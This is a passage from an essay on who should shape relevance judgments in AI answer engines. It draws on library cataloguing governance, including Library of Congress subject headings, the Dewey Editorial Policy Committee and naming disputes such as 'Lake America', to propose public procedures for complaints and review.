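These objections to treating clicks as votes don't apply to listening to searchers. Simpson's interviews in New Zealand let people describe what they had been unable to find, which clicks can't record.

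### Authors and site owners

Authors depend on readers finding their work. The owner of a small clinic's website knows what its pages say and will probably notice a fall in visitors long before any reader notices that the clinic is missing from answers. Owners also have good reason to want a ranking that doesn't depend on buying advertisements.

Library practice gives authors limited say in how their books are catalogued. A Library of Congress instruction asks cataloguers to consider an author's intent, but Bailund and colleagues show why they can't simply follow it. The Library's subject headings include "Holocaust denial literature". If cataloguers accepted what Holocaust deniers claim to be writing, they would put those books under "Holocaust, Jewish (1939-1945)", alongside histories of the Holocaust.

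Site owners also have a stronger incentive to manipulate the judgment. Generative engine optimisation means writing pages so that answer engines cite them. Some of its techniques help readers, such as stating the main point clearly and giving sources, but others may only exploit a model's preferences, such as those Fang and colleagues found for recent dates and Yu and colleagues found for longer passages. An owner could use either preference to get cited without telling readers anything new.

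Fair exposure could mean that the same rules apply to every site and that owners can point out mistakes, but it can't mean a guaranteed share of citations. An owner's self-interest is a reason to check their evidence but a poor reason to ignore it, since a company can check most such complaints without trusting the owner. For example, the company can check whether a page contains the sentence that an answer attributed to it.

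### Subject experts and cataloguers

Experts can recognise an outdated treatment or a missing body of research that most searchers would overlook. Cataloguers know how changing one heading affects others. Replacing "Mormons" meant preparing changes to every heading that contained the word, and libraries that replaced "Aliens" with "Noncitizens" without checking also applied the new term to beings from outer space. Badger, Bailund and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the SAC Working Group on External Review*, surveyed 31 vocabularies and classifications and recommended an external review board for those of the Library of Congress.

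However, experts made many of the categories that later critics attacked. Early anthropologists, for example, were considered experts on Indigenous peoples at the time. Specialists may also misjudge what other people need, since their relevance judgments can differ from those of non-experts. A cardiologist can judge whether a page about heart attacks is accurate, but may be worse at judging whether a frightened patient will find it useful.

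Professionals cannot count on being heard either. The Library's quarterly meeting in January 2025 considered the proposal on gender-critical feminism. The 75 places for outsiders filled within hours, and the Library lifted the limit after complaints on a mailing list.

### Elected governments

Voters can remove a legislator but not a search engineer or a member of the Homosaurus Collective. If answer engines affect public health and elections, the public has a fair claim to some control over them through its representatives. The claim is stronger for a library that taxpayers fund. On Everybody's Libraries, Ockerbloom notes that the Library of Congress's main user is ultimately Congress. In *Library Neutrality and Pluralism* (2023), the Canadian librarian Michael Dudley argues that public libraries act for the governments that fund them and should not adopt ideological aims beyond their mandate.

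The US Congress and president have both intervened in subject headings. Congress's 2017 directive set out a procedure that outside librarians can also use and left the choice of words to the Library, while the presidential orders of 2025 and 2026 each fixed a particular name. An election gives a president authority to run the government, but it doesn't show what people call a lake, and the Canadians who live beside Lake Ontario couldn't vote in that election.

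The 2017 directive is an imperfect model because it followed an attempt to dictate the headings. Governments can also apply pressure through funding. In April 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a grant for a Spanish version of the Homosaurus, though the team still finished the translation. Similar pressure on an answer engine could affect far more than one name, as the allegations in *Zhang v. Baidu* suggest.

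### The companies

An answer engine makes far too many relevance judgments for a committee to consider each one. The company that runs it knows how the system works and sees attempts at manipulation that outsiders don't. It may also be liable when an answer is false. The history of library cataloguing supports giving one body day-to-day control, since shared headings have saved libraries a great deal of work.

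The comparison fails on motive, because the Library of Congress doesn't compete with the publishers whose books it catalogues, while Google and Baidu both have services of their own to favour. Readers also can't change an answer they dislike, as a library can change a heading in its own catalogue. They can only go elsewhere. And a company's account of what it controls may be unreliable, as Ex Libris's seems to have been when the Tulsa searches failed.

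### Three principles and one failed search

These claims reflect a disagreement about what would make a catalogue or an answer fair. One side defends neutrality, which most Canadian academic librarians define as not taking sides, according to a 2024 study that Bailund and colleagues cite. In the same study, 58% disagreed that being neutral is ethical. Some defenders mean something narrower. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2022) discusses James LaRue, for whom a neutral library refuses to deny people access because of how they think.

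Dudley prefers to talk about pluralism, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people in a diverse society hold too many ideas of a good life for anyone to impose a single one. On this view, neutrality is only a means, and it applies to a library's procedures and treatment of users as well as its opinions. Dudley accepts that the old schemes misrepresented some people and wants gradual reform. He thinks users should be able to complain through a transparent process, but that nobody has a right to avoid ideas they dislike.

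Bailund and colleagues argue for equity, because treating everyone alike keeps people unequal if they start from unequal positions. They distinguish "neutral", meaning indifferent, from "unbiased", meaning fair, and want the Library to give sources from the people being described priority over its traditional authorities. The *Cataloguing Code of Ethics* (2021), written by the Cataloging Ethics Steering Committee, a group from the United States, Canada and Britain, supports their position. It states that "neither cataloguing nor cataloguers are neutral", and its ten principles commit cataloguers to treating all standards as biased, taking responsibility for their decisions and working with users. The ALA's cataloguing division endorsed the code that August. The code gives no rule for cases in which users and the people being described want different things.

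LaRue, Dudley, and Bailund and colleagues would presumably all object to the library assistant returning an error for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre", although a filter that avoids disturbing subjects is arguably a way of not taking sides. Their principles diverge on what the assistant should return instead, for example if it can find recent histories and survivors' testimony but also articles from the 1920s that blame Black residents for the violence.

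A neutral assistant would rank all of these by the same test and repeat whichever name the student typed. If the old articles matched the query best, they would come first. A pluralist assistant would explain both names, show how accounts differ, and let the student judge. It needn't treat every account as equally sound, because Dudley also wants libraries to respect what people can demonstrate about the world. An assistant designed for equity would use "massacre" even when the student typed "riot", and would include survivors' testimony even if it ranked low. It would also identify the old articles as hostile, much as LCSH does with Holocaust denial.

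The principles also differ on how much weight an objection to the word "riot" should carry when it comes from a survivor's granddaughter. Under neutrality, her complaint counts the same as anyone else's. A pluralist would owe her a public answer but might keep both names. Under equity, her community's preference would normally prevail.

Neutrality is less helpful than equity or pluralism for choosing sources, because any ranking puts some sources above others. It is much more useful as a rule for handling complaints, where it means a company can't dismiss an objection because of who made it. Equity is better for finding what a ranking has left out, but someone still has to decide which omissions are unjust. Pluralism seems the safest default for an answer on a disputed subject, provided the designers look for missing accounts first. Otherwise the answer will show only the range of views in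 the sources that were easiest to retrieve.

### Dividing the three rights

The library record can't prove who should have which right. The division below is a judgement about what the evidence supports.

| Claimant | To be heard | To receive reasons | To decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People described | Yes | Yes | Their own name, if they broadly agree on it |
| Searchers | Yes | When a rule blocks or changes an answer | Preferences for their own searches |
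| Authors and site owners | Yes | When a rule or penalty affects their site | Whether to withdraw their pages |
| Experts and cataloguers | Yes | Yes | Only what others delegate to them |
| Elected governments | Yes, in public | Yes | General rules, but not single results |
| Companies | Yes, when others set the rules | Yes, from regulators and courts | Everyday judgments, but not disputes over their own services |

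The right to be heard should be broad because anyone can raise a useful objection. A reader with a map, but no expertise or group affiliation, could have told the Library that the Bay of Campeche isn't in American waters. But 300 copies of the same objection should count as one argument.

Reasons matter because they let other people find mistakes, as critics did in the Library's rejection of "White flight". An answer engine can't explain every ranking, and a model's explanation of its own choice may be wrong. But the company that runs the engine can explain the rules that people wrote and respond when someone shows a consistent pattern.

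The right to decide should be narrow, since each claimant has interests that conflict with other people's. The best exception is a group's own name, because the group bears most of the harm from a bad name and a cross-reference lets everyone else keep searching under the old one. The case for this exception is weaker when members disagree or when the name makes a claim about other people.

It is harder to say whether outsiders should ever overrule a company on an ordinary question of relevance. Few library precedents support a veto, but the Library of Congress's decisions in 2025 show that advice alone can fail. That year it cancelled "Indians" on the recommendation of its Indigenous consultants, but it also restored the name "Mount McKinley" after the ALA's Subject Analysis Committee had warned that Indigenous Alaskans opposed it.

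## Library procedures that could be applied to answer engines

A company that runs an answer engine could hear objections and give reasons without handing over control of its product. Libraries already have a similar arrangement with the Dewey Decimal Classification, which is privately owned. A committee of outside librarians reviews changes before they take effect.

### The Dewey committee

*The Dewey Decimal Classification* (Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz, 2009) states that OCLC, a library cooperative, has owned the copyright to the Dewey scheme since July 1988 and pays for its development. OCLC's editors look for new topics in its catalogue of library holdings, and the ten-member Editorial Policy Committee reviews their proposals. The committee has existed in its present form since the early 1950s, long before OCLC bought the scheme. The ALA set up an earlier advisory committee in 1916, but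 it did not last, and *Governance and Revision of the DDC* (Satija and Kyrios, 2023) describes it as ineffective.

OCLC's *Dewey Services* lists the ten members and the bodies that nominated them. OCLC nominated four and the ALA three. British and European groups of Dewey users nominated one each, and the Library of Congress has a permanent seat. Six members work outside the United States. All ten come from the library and indexing professions, so no member represents people who only borrow books.

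Formally, the committee only makes recommendations to OCLC. In practice it seems to have more influence, since Satija (2013) writes in *Briefs on the 19th (1979) to the 23rd Edition (2011)* that the chief editor carries out its decisions.

Anyone can email the Dewey editors a suggestion. The editors research how much literature exists on the topic, decide whether the scheme needs a new topic or a change to an old one, and write a formal proposal, which OCLC calls an "exhibit". An editorial review committee reviews it twice before it reaches the ten members. OCLC's *Debiasing Dewey* (2023) gives the example of drag performance, which the editors took up after a librarian's request. The number for acting didn't quite fit, and the one for "Transvestism" was in a group of sexual practices, so the editors created a new number, 792.72, under stage presentation.

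For decades the public saw little of this. The editors published occasional discussion papers. OCLC's *Discussion papers* lists, for example, a draft on the historical periods of Islam with a deadline of 1 August 2010, and a revised draft with a deadline about six weeks later. In February 2019, OCLC opened its research to everyone and began inviting comments on proposals before adopting them. Kyrios, the senior Dewey editor, posted eleven proposals about five weeks before the committee's July 2025 meeting, including one on drone ships and one to replace "Micmac" with "Mi'kmaq". People could comment online, by email or directly to committee members, who would then vote.

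At its July 2026 meeting, the committee sent back a revision of 006.3, the number for artificial intelligence. OCLC says the members mostly agreed with the approach but "just wanted more for this hot topic". Until the editors finish a new version, cataloguers can still use 006.3 and combine it with other numbers. The scheme already has about a dozen such combinations, for AI in plant diseases, personnel management, art and other fields. The next electronic meeting will probably be in January.

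So the committee does more than approve whatever the editors bring it. But OCLC can easily meet a request for more detail about AI, and a recommendation that cut its revenue would be a much harder test.

Publishing a draft doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. On OCLC's *Dewey Services* discussion board, none of the nine posts on display showed any comments, including three that announced proposals for review. (OCLC moved the older posts there from a blog, and people may have commented by email or before the move.) Organised users probably have more effect. *Dewey Update Breakfast* (Kyrios, Fox and colleagues, 2019) describes a European users' group, whose members include several national libraries, that coordinates proposals and has helped revise Dewey's treatment of law, education and archaeology. The editors also seek out specialists. *DDC Newsletter* (OCLC, 2010) mentions new historical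 periods for Africa that drew on outside reviewers' comments.

Satija writes that only a few libraries adopt changes after they are approved, while the rest keep the edition they started with. An answer engine's owner can apply a new rule everywhere at once, which avoids this problem but also means that a bad rule takes effect everywhere.

### Nine procedures and their counterparts

| Procedure | What it does in libraries | Counterpart in an answer engine |
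|---|---|---|
| Proposal with evidence | Lets outsiders ask for a change in a form that staff can check | A filing with queries that anyone can repeat |
| Public draft and comment period | Lets people find mistakes before a change takes effect | A draft trigger rule, source rule or grading instruction |
| Published reasons for refusal | Let people find mistakes in a decision | A public reply that cites the rule |
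| Scope note | Defines what a heading covers | A definition of "sensitive topic" or "trustworthy" |
| Cross-reference | Leads from an old name to the same works | A link between names, with a test that both bring up the same sources |
| Dated change record | Shows what changed and when | A log of changes to rules, prompts and models |
| Outside editorial committee | Reviews an owner's changes | A panel that reviews rules and hears appeals |
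| Parallel vocabulary | Gives a community its own headings beside the standard ones | An outside list of names or sources that users can switch on |
| Local override | Lets one library depart from the standard | Settings that a school, hospital or library controls |

These procedures are easiest to apply to rules that people wrote, such as trigger rules, guidelines for human raters, instructions to a model that grades documents, and lists of sites that the engine may or may not use as sources. These are all texts, so a critic can quote a line and suggest a better one.

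A proposal needs a standard of evidence and someone with a duty to read it. SACO has both but mainly serves institutions. Dewey's editors do more of the research themselves, which helps people who can see that something is wrong but can't draft a replacement. An answer engine company could do the same. The person filing would give the query, the date, the place and a copy of the answer, and the company would find out which rule applied. Because answers vary between attempts, staff would have to repeat the query before deciding. If the company required people to audit hundreds of queries before complaining, hardly anyone but researchers and businesses would file.

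A comment period has to be long enough, and people have to know about it. It fails when the owner rushes it, as the Library of Congress did with the heading for the Gulf of Mexico, or when staff count emails instead of weighing arguments. Companies should correct urgent faults first and take comments afterwards, for example when an answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug.

Published reasons are useful only if they are specific. Critics could check the Library's refusal of "White flight" because it included a factual claim about other headings, but they would have nothing to check in a reply that an answer "meets our quality standards". The reasons also have to come from someone who knows why the system behaved as it did, not from the model.

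Scope notes can prevent some refusals. Bailund and colleagues report that the Library rejected "Jim Crow laws" in 2019 partly because it feared that cataloguers would use the heading only for books with that phrase in the title. They reply that a scope note could have dealt with this, as scope notes and new terms had done when people confused "Romance literature", meaning literature in languages such as French and Spanish, with love stories. An answer engine could add a scope note to its trigger rule. A note on "sensitive topics" might include requests for instructions on hurting someone and exclude historical research on lynching.

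But people don't always follow a scope note. Dewey put gender identity under a number for sexual disorders, close to sex addiction and the sexual abuse of children. The scheme told cataloguers to put some books on the subject elsewhere, but according to *Debiasing Dewey* they didn't always do so. Models, by contrast, can be too sensitive to how an instruction is worded. In Microsoft's tests, paraphrases of one grading prompt gave very different levels of agreement with human assessors, so a company that rewrites a definition to make it clearer may also change the grades. It would therefore have to publish the exact wording that the model receives and test each revision.

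Dewey's editors update the online scheme several times a week, so an answer engine that changes often can still keep a change record. The harder problem is that a new model can interpret the same rule differently. If the log covers only the rules, an answer could change without a log entry, so the log must also include the model's version.

### Choosing something other than the standard

When the owner refuses a change, people can still use a parallel vocabulary or a local override. Dewey has several official ways to depart from the standard. It gives 21st-century American fiction in English the number 813.6, and Library and Archives Canada adds a C for Canadian fiction, making it C813.6. The German edition divides the Cologne region more finely than the English edition does, but a library using the English edition can shorten the German numbers and still understand them. With both methods,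 libraries can still benefit from shared records.

According to Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*, each library can decide which kinds of AI cataloguing suggestions it sees from OCLC, and cataloguers can accept or ignore them. Their choices also help improve later suggestions. That could make the tool more useful, but the choices of a small library with unusual needs may have little influence compared with everyone else's.

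An answer engine could let a hospital choose its medical sources or let a user load a list of Māori place names. The company would have to publish a format for such lists and make the engine apply them. An update could easily break this arrangement, just as new software in 2004 stopped readers from browsing Xwi7xwa's headings. Someone could also use a list to remove every source that might correct a false belief, so the engine should display which list is active.

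The other danger is that an override becomes a reason not to change the default. The Library has already referred cataloguers to the Homosaurus when refusing a heading for its own list. Most people never change a default, so they would not benefit from the override.

### A public set of contested queries

Many complaints about answer engines won't concern a written rule. Suppose an engine keeps leaving out patients' accounts of heart attacks, though nobody at the company told it to. A critic has no equivalent of a library subject heading to challenge, so somebody has to create one.

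A public set of contested queries could work. Each entry would have a permanent number, the query and several paraphrases, the objection, a test for whether the company has fixed the problem, and a dated list of results. NIST's test topics also pair a query with a description of what the searcher wants, but each describes only one searcher. An entry for "heart attack" could describe both a person with chest pain and one recovering at home. The test might then require the engine to include something for each person in its answer, or to ask which one is searching.

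People can write such a test if they agree on a fault, such as an answer that never cites a patient, even if they disagree about what a perfect answer would be. A short program could check for simple faults. Agichtein and colleagues designed their grading programs to give the same result on every run, which would help when a company and its critics disagree about whether an answer passed. Their programs grade documents rather than finished answers, though, and a program that looks for particular words would miss subtler faults.

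The set would be biased towards people with time and good connections, who would file more entries, so a panel should add queries from groups that seldom complain, perhaps after interviews like those Sally Simpson held with Māori library users. The company might also correct only the listed queries, so the panel should keep some test queries private and replace them regularly.

### What does not carry over to learned weights

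The numbers inside a trained model have no headings or scope notes. If a company published a draft of proposed changes to millions of them, nobody could comment usefully. Even the company's engineers would have to run the new model and look at its answers to work out the effects.

A cataloguer can add a cross-reference without changing anything else, but engineers usually can't be sure that changing one learned association will change nothing else. Extra training that strengthens the association between patients' accounts and "heart attack" might also push forums above hospital pages in searches about cancer.

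The procedures can still apply to what the model does. A company could state a target, publish test results from before and after retraining, and explain why it accepted any side effects. This is a weaker form of review because a test covers only the queries it includes. The tests also have to be repeated for every new model, whereas a subject heading stays corrected until somebody edits it.

### Residents contest "Lake America"

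The following case is invented, but the evidence in it is real. An answer engine calls Lake Ontario "Lake America" when it tells people in the United States about swimming conditions there, and residents of Oswego, a New York port on the lake, object.

The residents file twelve queries, each tried on three days, with copies of the answers. Friends across the lake in Kingston, Ontario, try the same queries and get "Lake Ontario". The residents ask the company to use the old name for everyone and drop the new one.

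Staff first check whether the name comes from a written rule, from federal web pages that the retriever found, or from the model's training. When they switch off a rule that tells the engine to use the name that is official in the user's country, "Lake Ontario" returns in most answers. The rule is the main cause, so the residents can propose changing it.

The residents' evidence is mixed. The Week's *Trump renames Lake Ontario amid Canada feud* quotes an assessment that the president's order probably binds only federal bodies, and reports that the governor of New York, the only state on the lake, won't use the new name. NPR's *Canada claps back at Trump's efforts to rename Lake Ontario* describes a billboard that Ontario's premier put up near the border, reading "Lake Ontario — Now and Always". The billboard shows the premier's view but is poor evidence of what everyone else calls the lake.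 The residents also cite OPB's *Trump signs order renaming Lake Ontario as 'Lake America'* (2026), which traces the old name to a Huron word, "oniatarí:io". The name therefore has a long history, but "Mohammedanism" was dropped despite its own long history.

Some evidence also supports the company's rule. Orleans Hub's *Trump decrees renaming of Lake Ontario to 'Lake America'* reproduces the order, which gave the Interior Secretary 30 days to rename the lake with the Board on Geographic Names. Wisconsin Geospatial News' *Lake Ontario Gets a New Name* reports that the Secretary's Order 3453 made the name official, "at least in the United States". Its official status supports using the new name in federal documents, but doesn't settle what a private company should call the lake.

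The best evidence is which name people near the lake type in their searches, and only the company has that data. The company publishes the monthly share of local searches that use each name. It leaves out searches copied from its own suggestions, because including them might count its own influence as public usage.

It then posts a draft for 30 days. For natural features that cross a border, the engine would use the name most common among people who live nearby, and would mention the official name once if it differs. A scope note excludes cities and disputed territory.

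The company receives 5,000 emails, nearly all copies of two letters, and treats them as two arguments. Four other comments are more useful. A sailor points out that federal charts may use the new name, so safety advice should always give both names. A Canadian asks not to see "Lake America" in answers that have nothing to do with the dispute. Someone asks what distance counts as "nearby". Another reader notices that the rule would also restore "Gulf of Mexico", an effect the draft didn't mention.

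The company adopts the rule with changes. It defines "nearby" as the counties and Canadian census divisions on the shore, requires both names in safety advice, and lists every other place the rule affects. It refuses to drop "Lake America" altogether because people will see that name on federal maps and search for it. It publishes these reasons with the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change.

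An outside panel now tests whether the change worked. It uses 200 queries about subjects such as ferries, fishing and water levels, half of them public and half private. An answer passes if it uses "Lake Ontario" as the main name and gives the official name where the rule requires it. Suppose 98 of the public queries pass but only 71 of the private ones. The standard error of the gap between the two pass rates is

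SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂] = √[(0.98 × 0.02)/100 + (0.71 × 0.29)/100] ≈ 0.047

The gap of 0.27 is more than five times that, so chance is a poor explanation, provided the queries aren't near copies of one another. The engineers most likely corrected the answers they knew about without fully applying the rule, so the entry stays open.

The panel also tests the cross-reference by comparing the sources for "Lake Ontario water level" and "Lake America water level". It shouldn't expect identical lists, because Grossman and colleagues found an average overlap of only 0.66 when they ran the same query twice in AI Overviews. If repeating a query here also gives an overlap of about 0.66, an average of 0.62 between the two names would suggest that the cross-reference works, while 0.20 would mean that the sources still depend heavily on which name someone types. The panel repeats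 both tests whenever the company changes the model.

### Volume, gaming and secrecy

The Dewey committee could not handle the volume of complaints about an answer engine. It had seven proposals for its electronic meeting in January 2025, according to Kyrios, and eleven for the July meeting. Some proposals cover many entries, but a product with a billion users could receive far more than eighteen complaints a year.

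The company's staff would have to group complaints by the rule or pattern behind them and send only general questions and appeals to a committee. Ten thousand objections to "Lake America", for example, would need only one decision. This sorting gives staff a lot of power, because a complaint put in the wrong group may never get a proper answer. The committee should therefore be able to inspect a random sample of the complaints that staff dismissed.

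A more serious objection is that both site owners and companies could game the system. Site owners could exploit published ranking signals, but that doesn't justify hiding a rule's purpose. Secrecy doesn't stop manipulation either, since Agichtein and colleagues note that query terms or instructions hidden in a document can already influence a model that judges it. Keeping test queries private would partly protect against gaming by companies. Agichtein and colleagues followed a similar principle when they froze their prompts before running them on the test collections.

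Companies will also object that their rules are trade secrets. Dewey is a limited precedent here because OCLC can publish proposals and copyright will still protect the scheme, whereas a company that publishes a trade secret loses it. Dewey also becomes more valuable when many libraries use the same numbers, but a search company gains nothing when a rival copies its ranking. These are good reasons to keep model weights and spam signals private, but weak reasons to hide a list of sensitive topics or the rule for naming a lake, which rivals could largely work out from the answers. Google already publishes its guidelines for human raters.

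A committee could review in confidence any material that has to stay secret. The public would then have to trust the committee, much as readers of a company's accounts trust an auditor.

### Cost and capture

Testing would be cheap. At the prices Agichtein and colleagues paid, writing grading programs for 10,000 contested queries would cost between $1,700 and $4,900. Hiring people to handle complaints would cost far more. If 5,000 complaints a year survived the initial sorting and each took one working day, the company would need about 23 full-time staff. Google could easily afford that, but a new competitor might not, so a legal duty should probably depend on a company's size, as the EU's extra duties for search engines do.

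A committee can also end up serving the owner. OCLC nominates four of the Dewey committee's ten members, pays for the work and doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. The committee gets some outside scrutiny because it reports each year to the ALA and the library profession as well as to OCLC. *Joint report of the liaisons* (Williams and Kyrios, 2026), one such report, appeared on a public ALA page in February. An answer engine's committee would need stronger protection because its advice could cost the company advertising revenue. Outside bodies could nominate most of the members for fixed terms, and the company could agree to publish its reasons whenever it rejected the committee's advice. Even then, members who hoped for research grants or jobs from the company might hesitate to criticise it.

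Government pressure can be harder to resist than pressure from the owner. Dewey's editorial office has been at the Library of Congress since 1923, and the Library describes its own classifiers and OCLC's editors as working there in one programme. This helps the editors notice new topics, but it also means they work in a building run by an agency that has renamed headings to match presidential orders. The committee's six members from other countries give it some independence, but they couldn't stop Congress or a president from pressuring the Library.

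Bailund and colleagues want outside librarians to have more power to decide, partly because a standard that many institutions control is harder for one government to change. That might work for libraries, which can refuse a heading and keep sharing records. A company with offices and customers in a country has to obey that country's laws, whatever its committee recommends. It can still publish a government's order, its legal authority and its date, and take comments on how to carry it out. Price and Weissert reported in *Trump signs order changing Lake Ontario to Lake America* that the new name was for use "in the United States". Even a company that felt bound by the order could therefore keep "Lake Ontario" for readers in Canada, as Google and Apple did on their maps.
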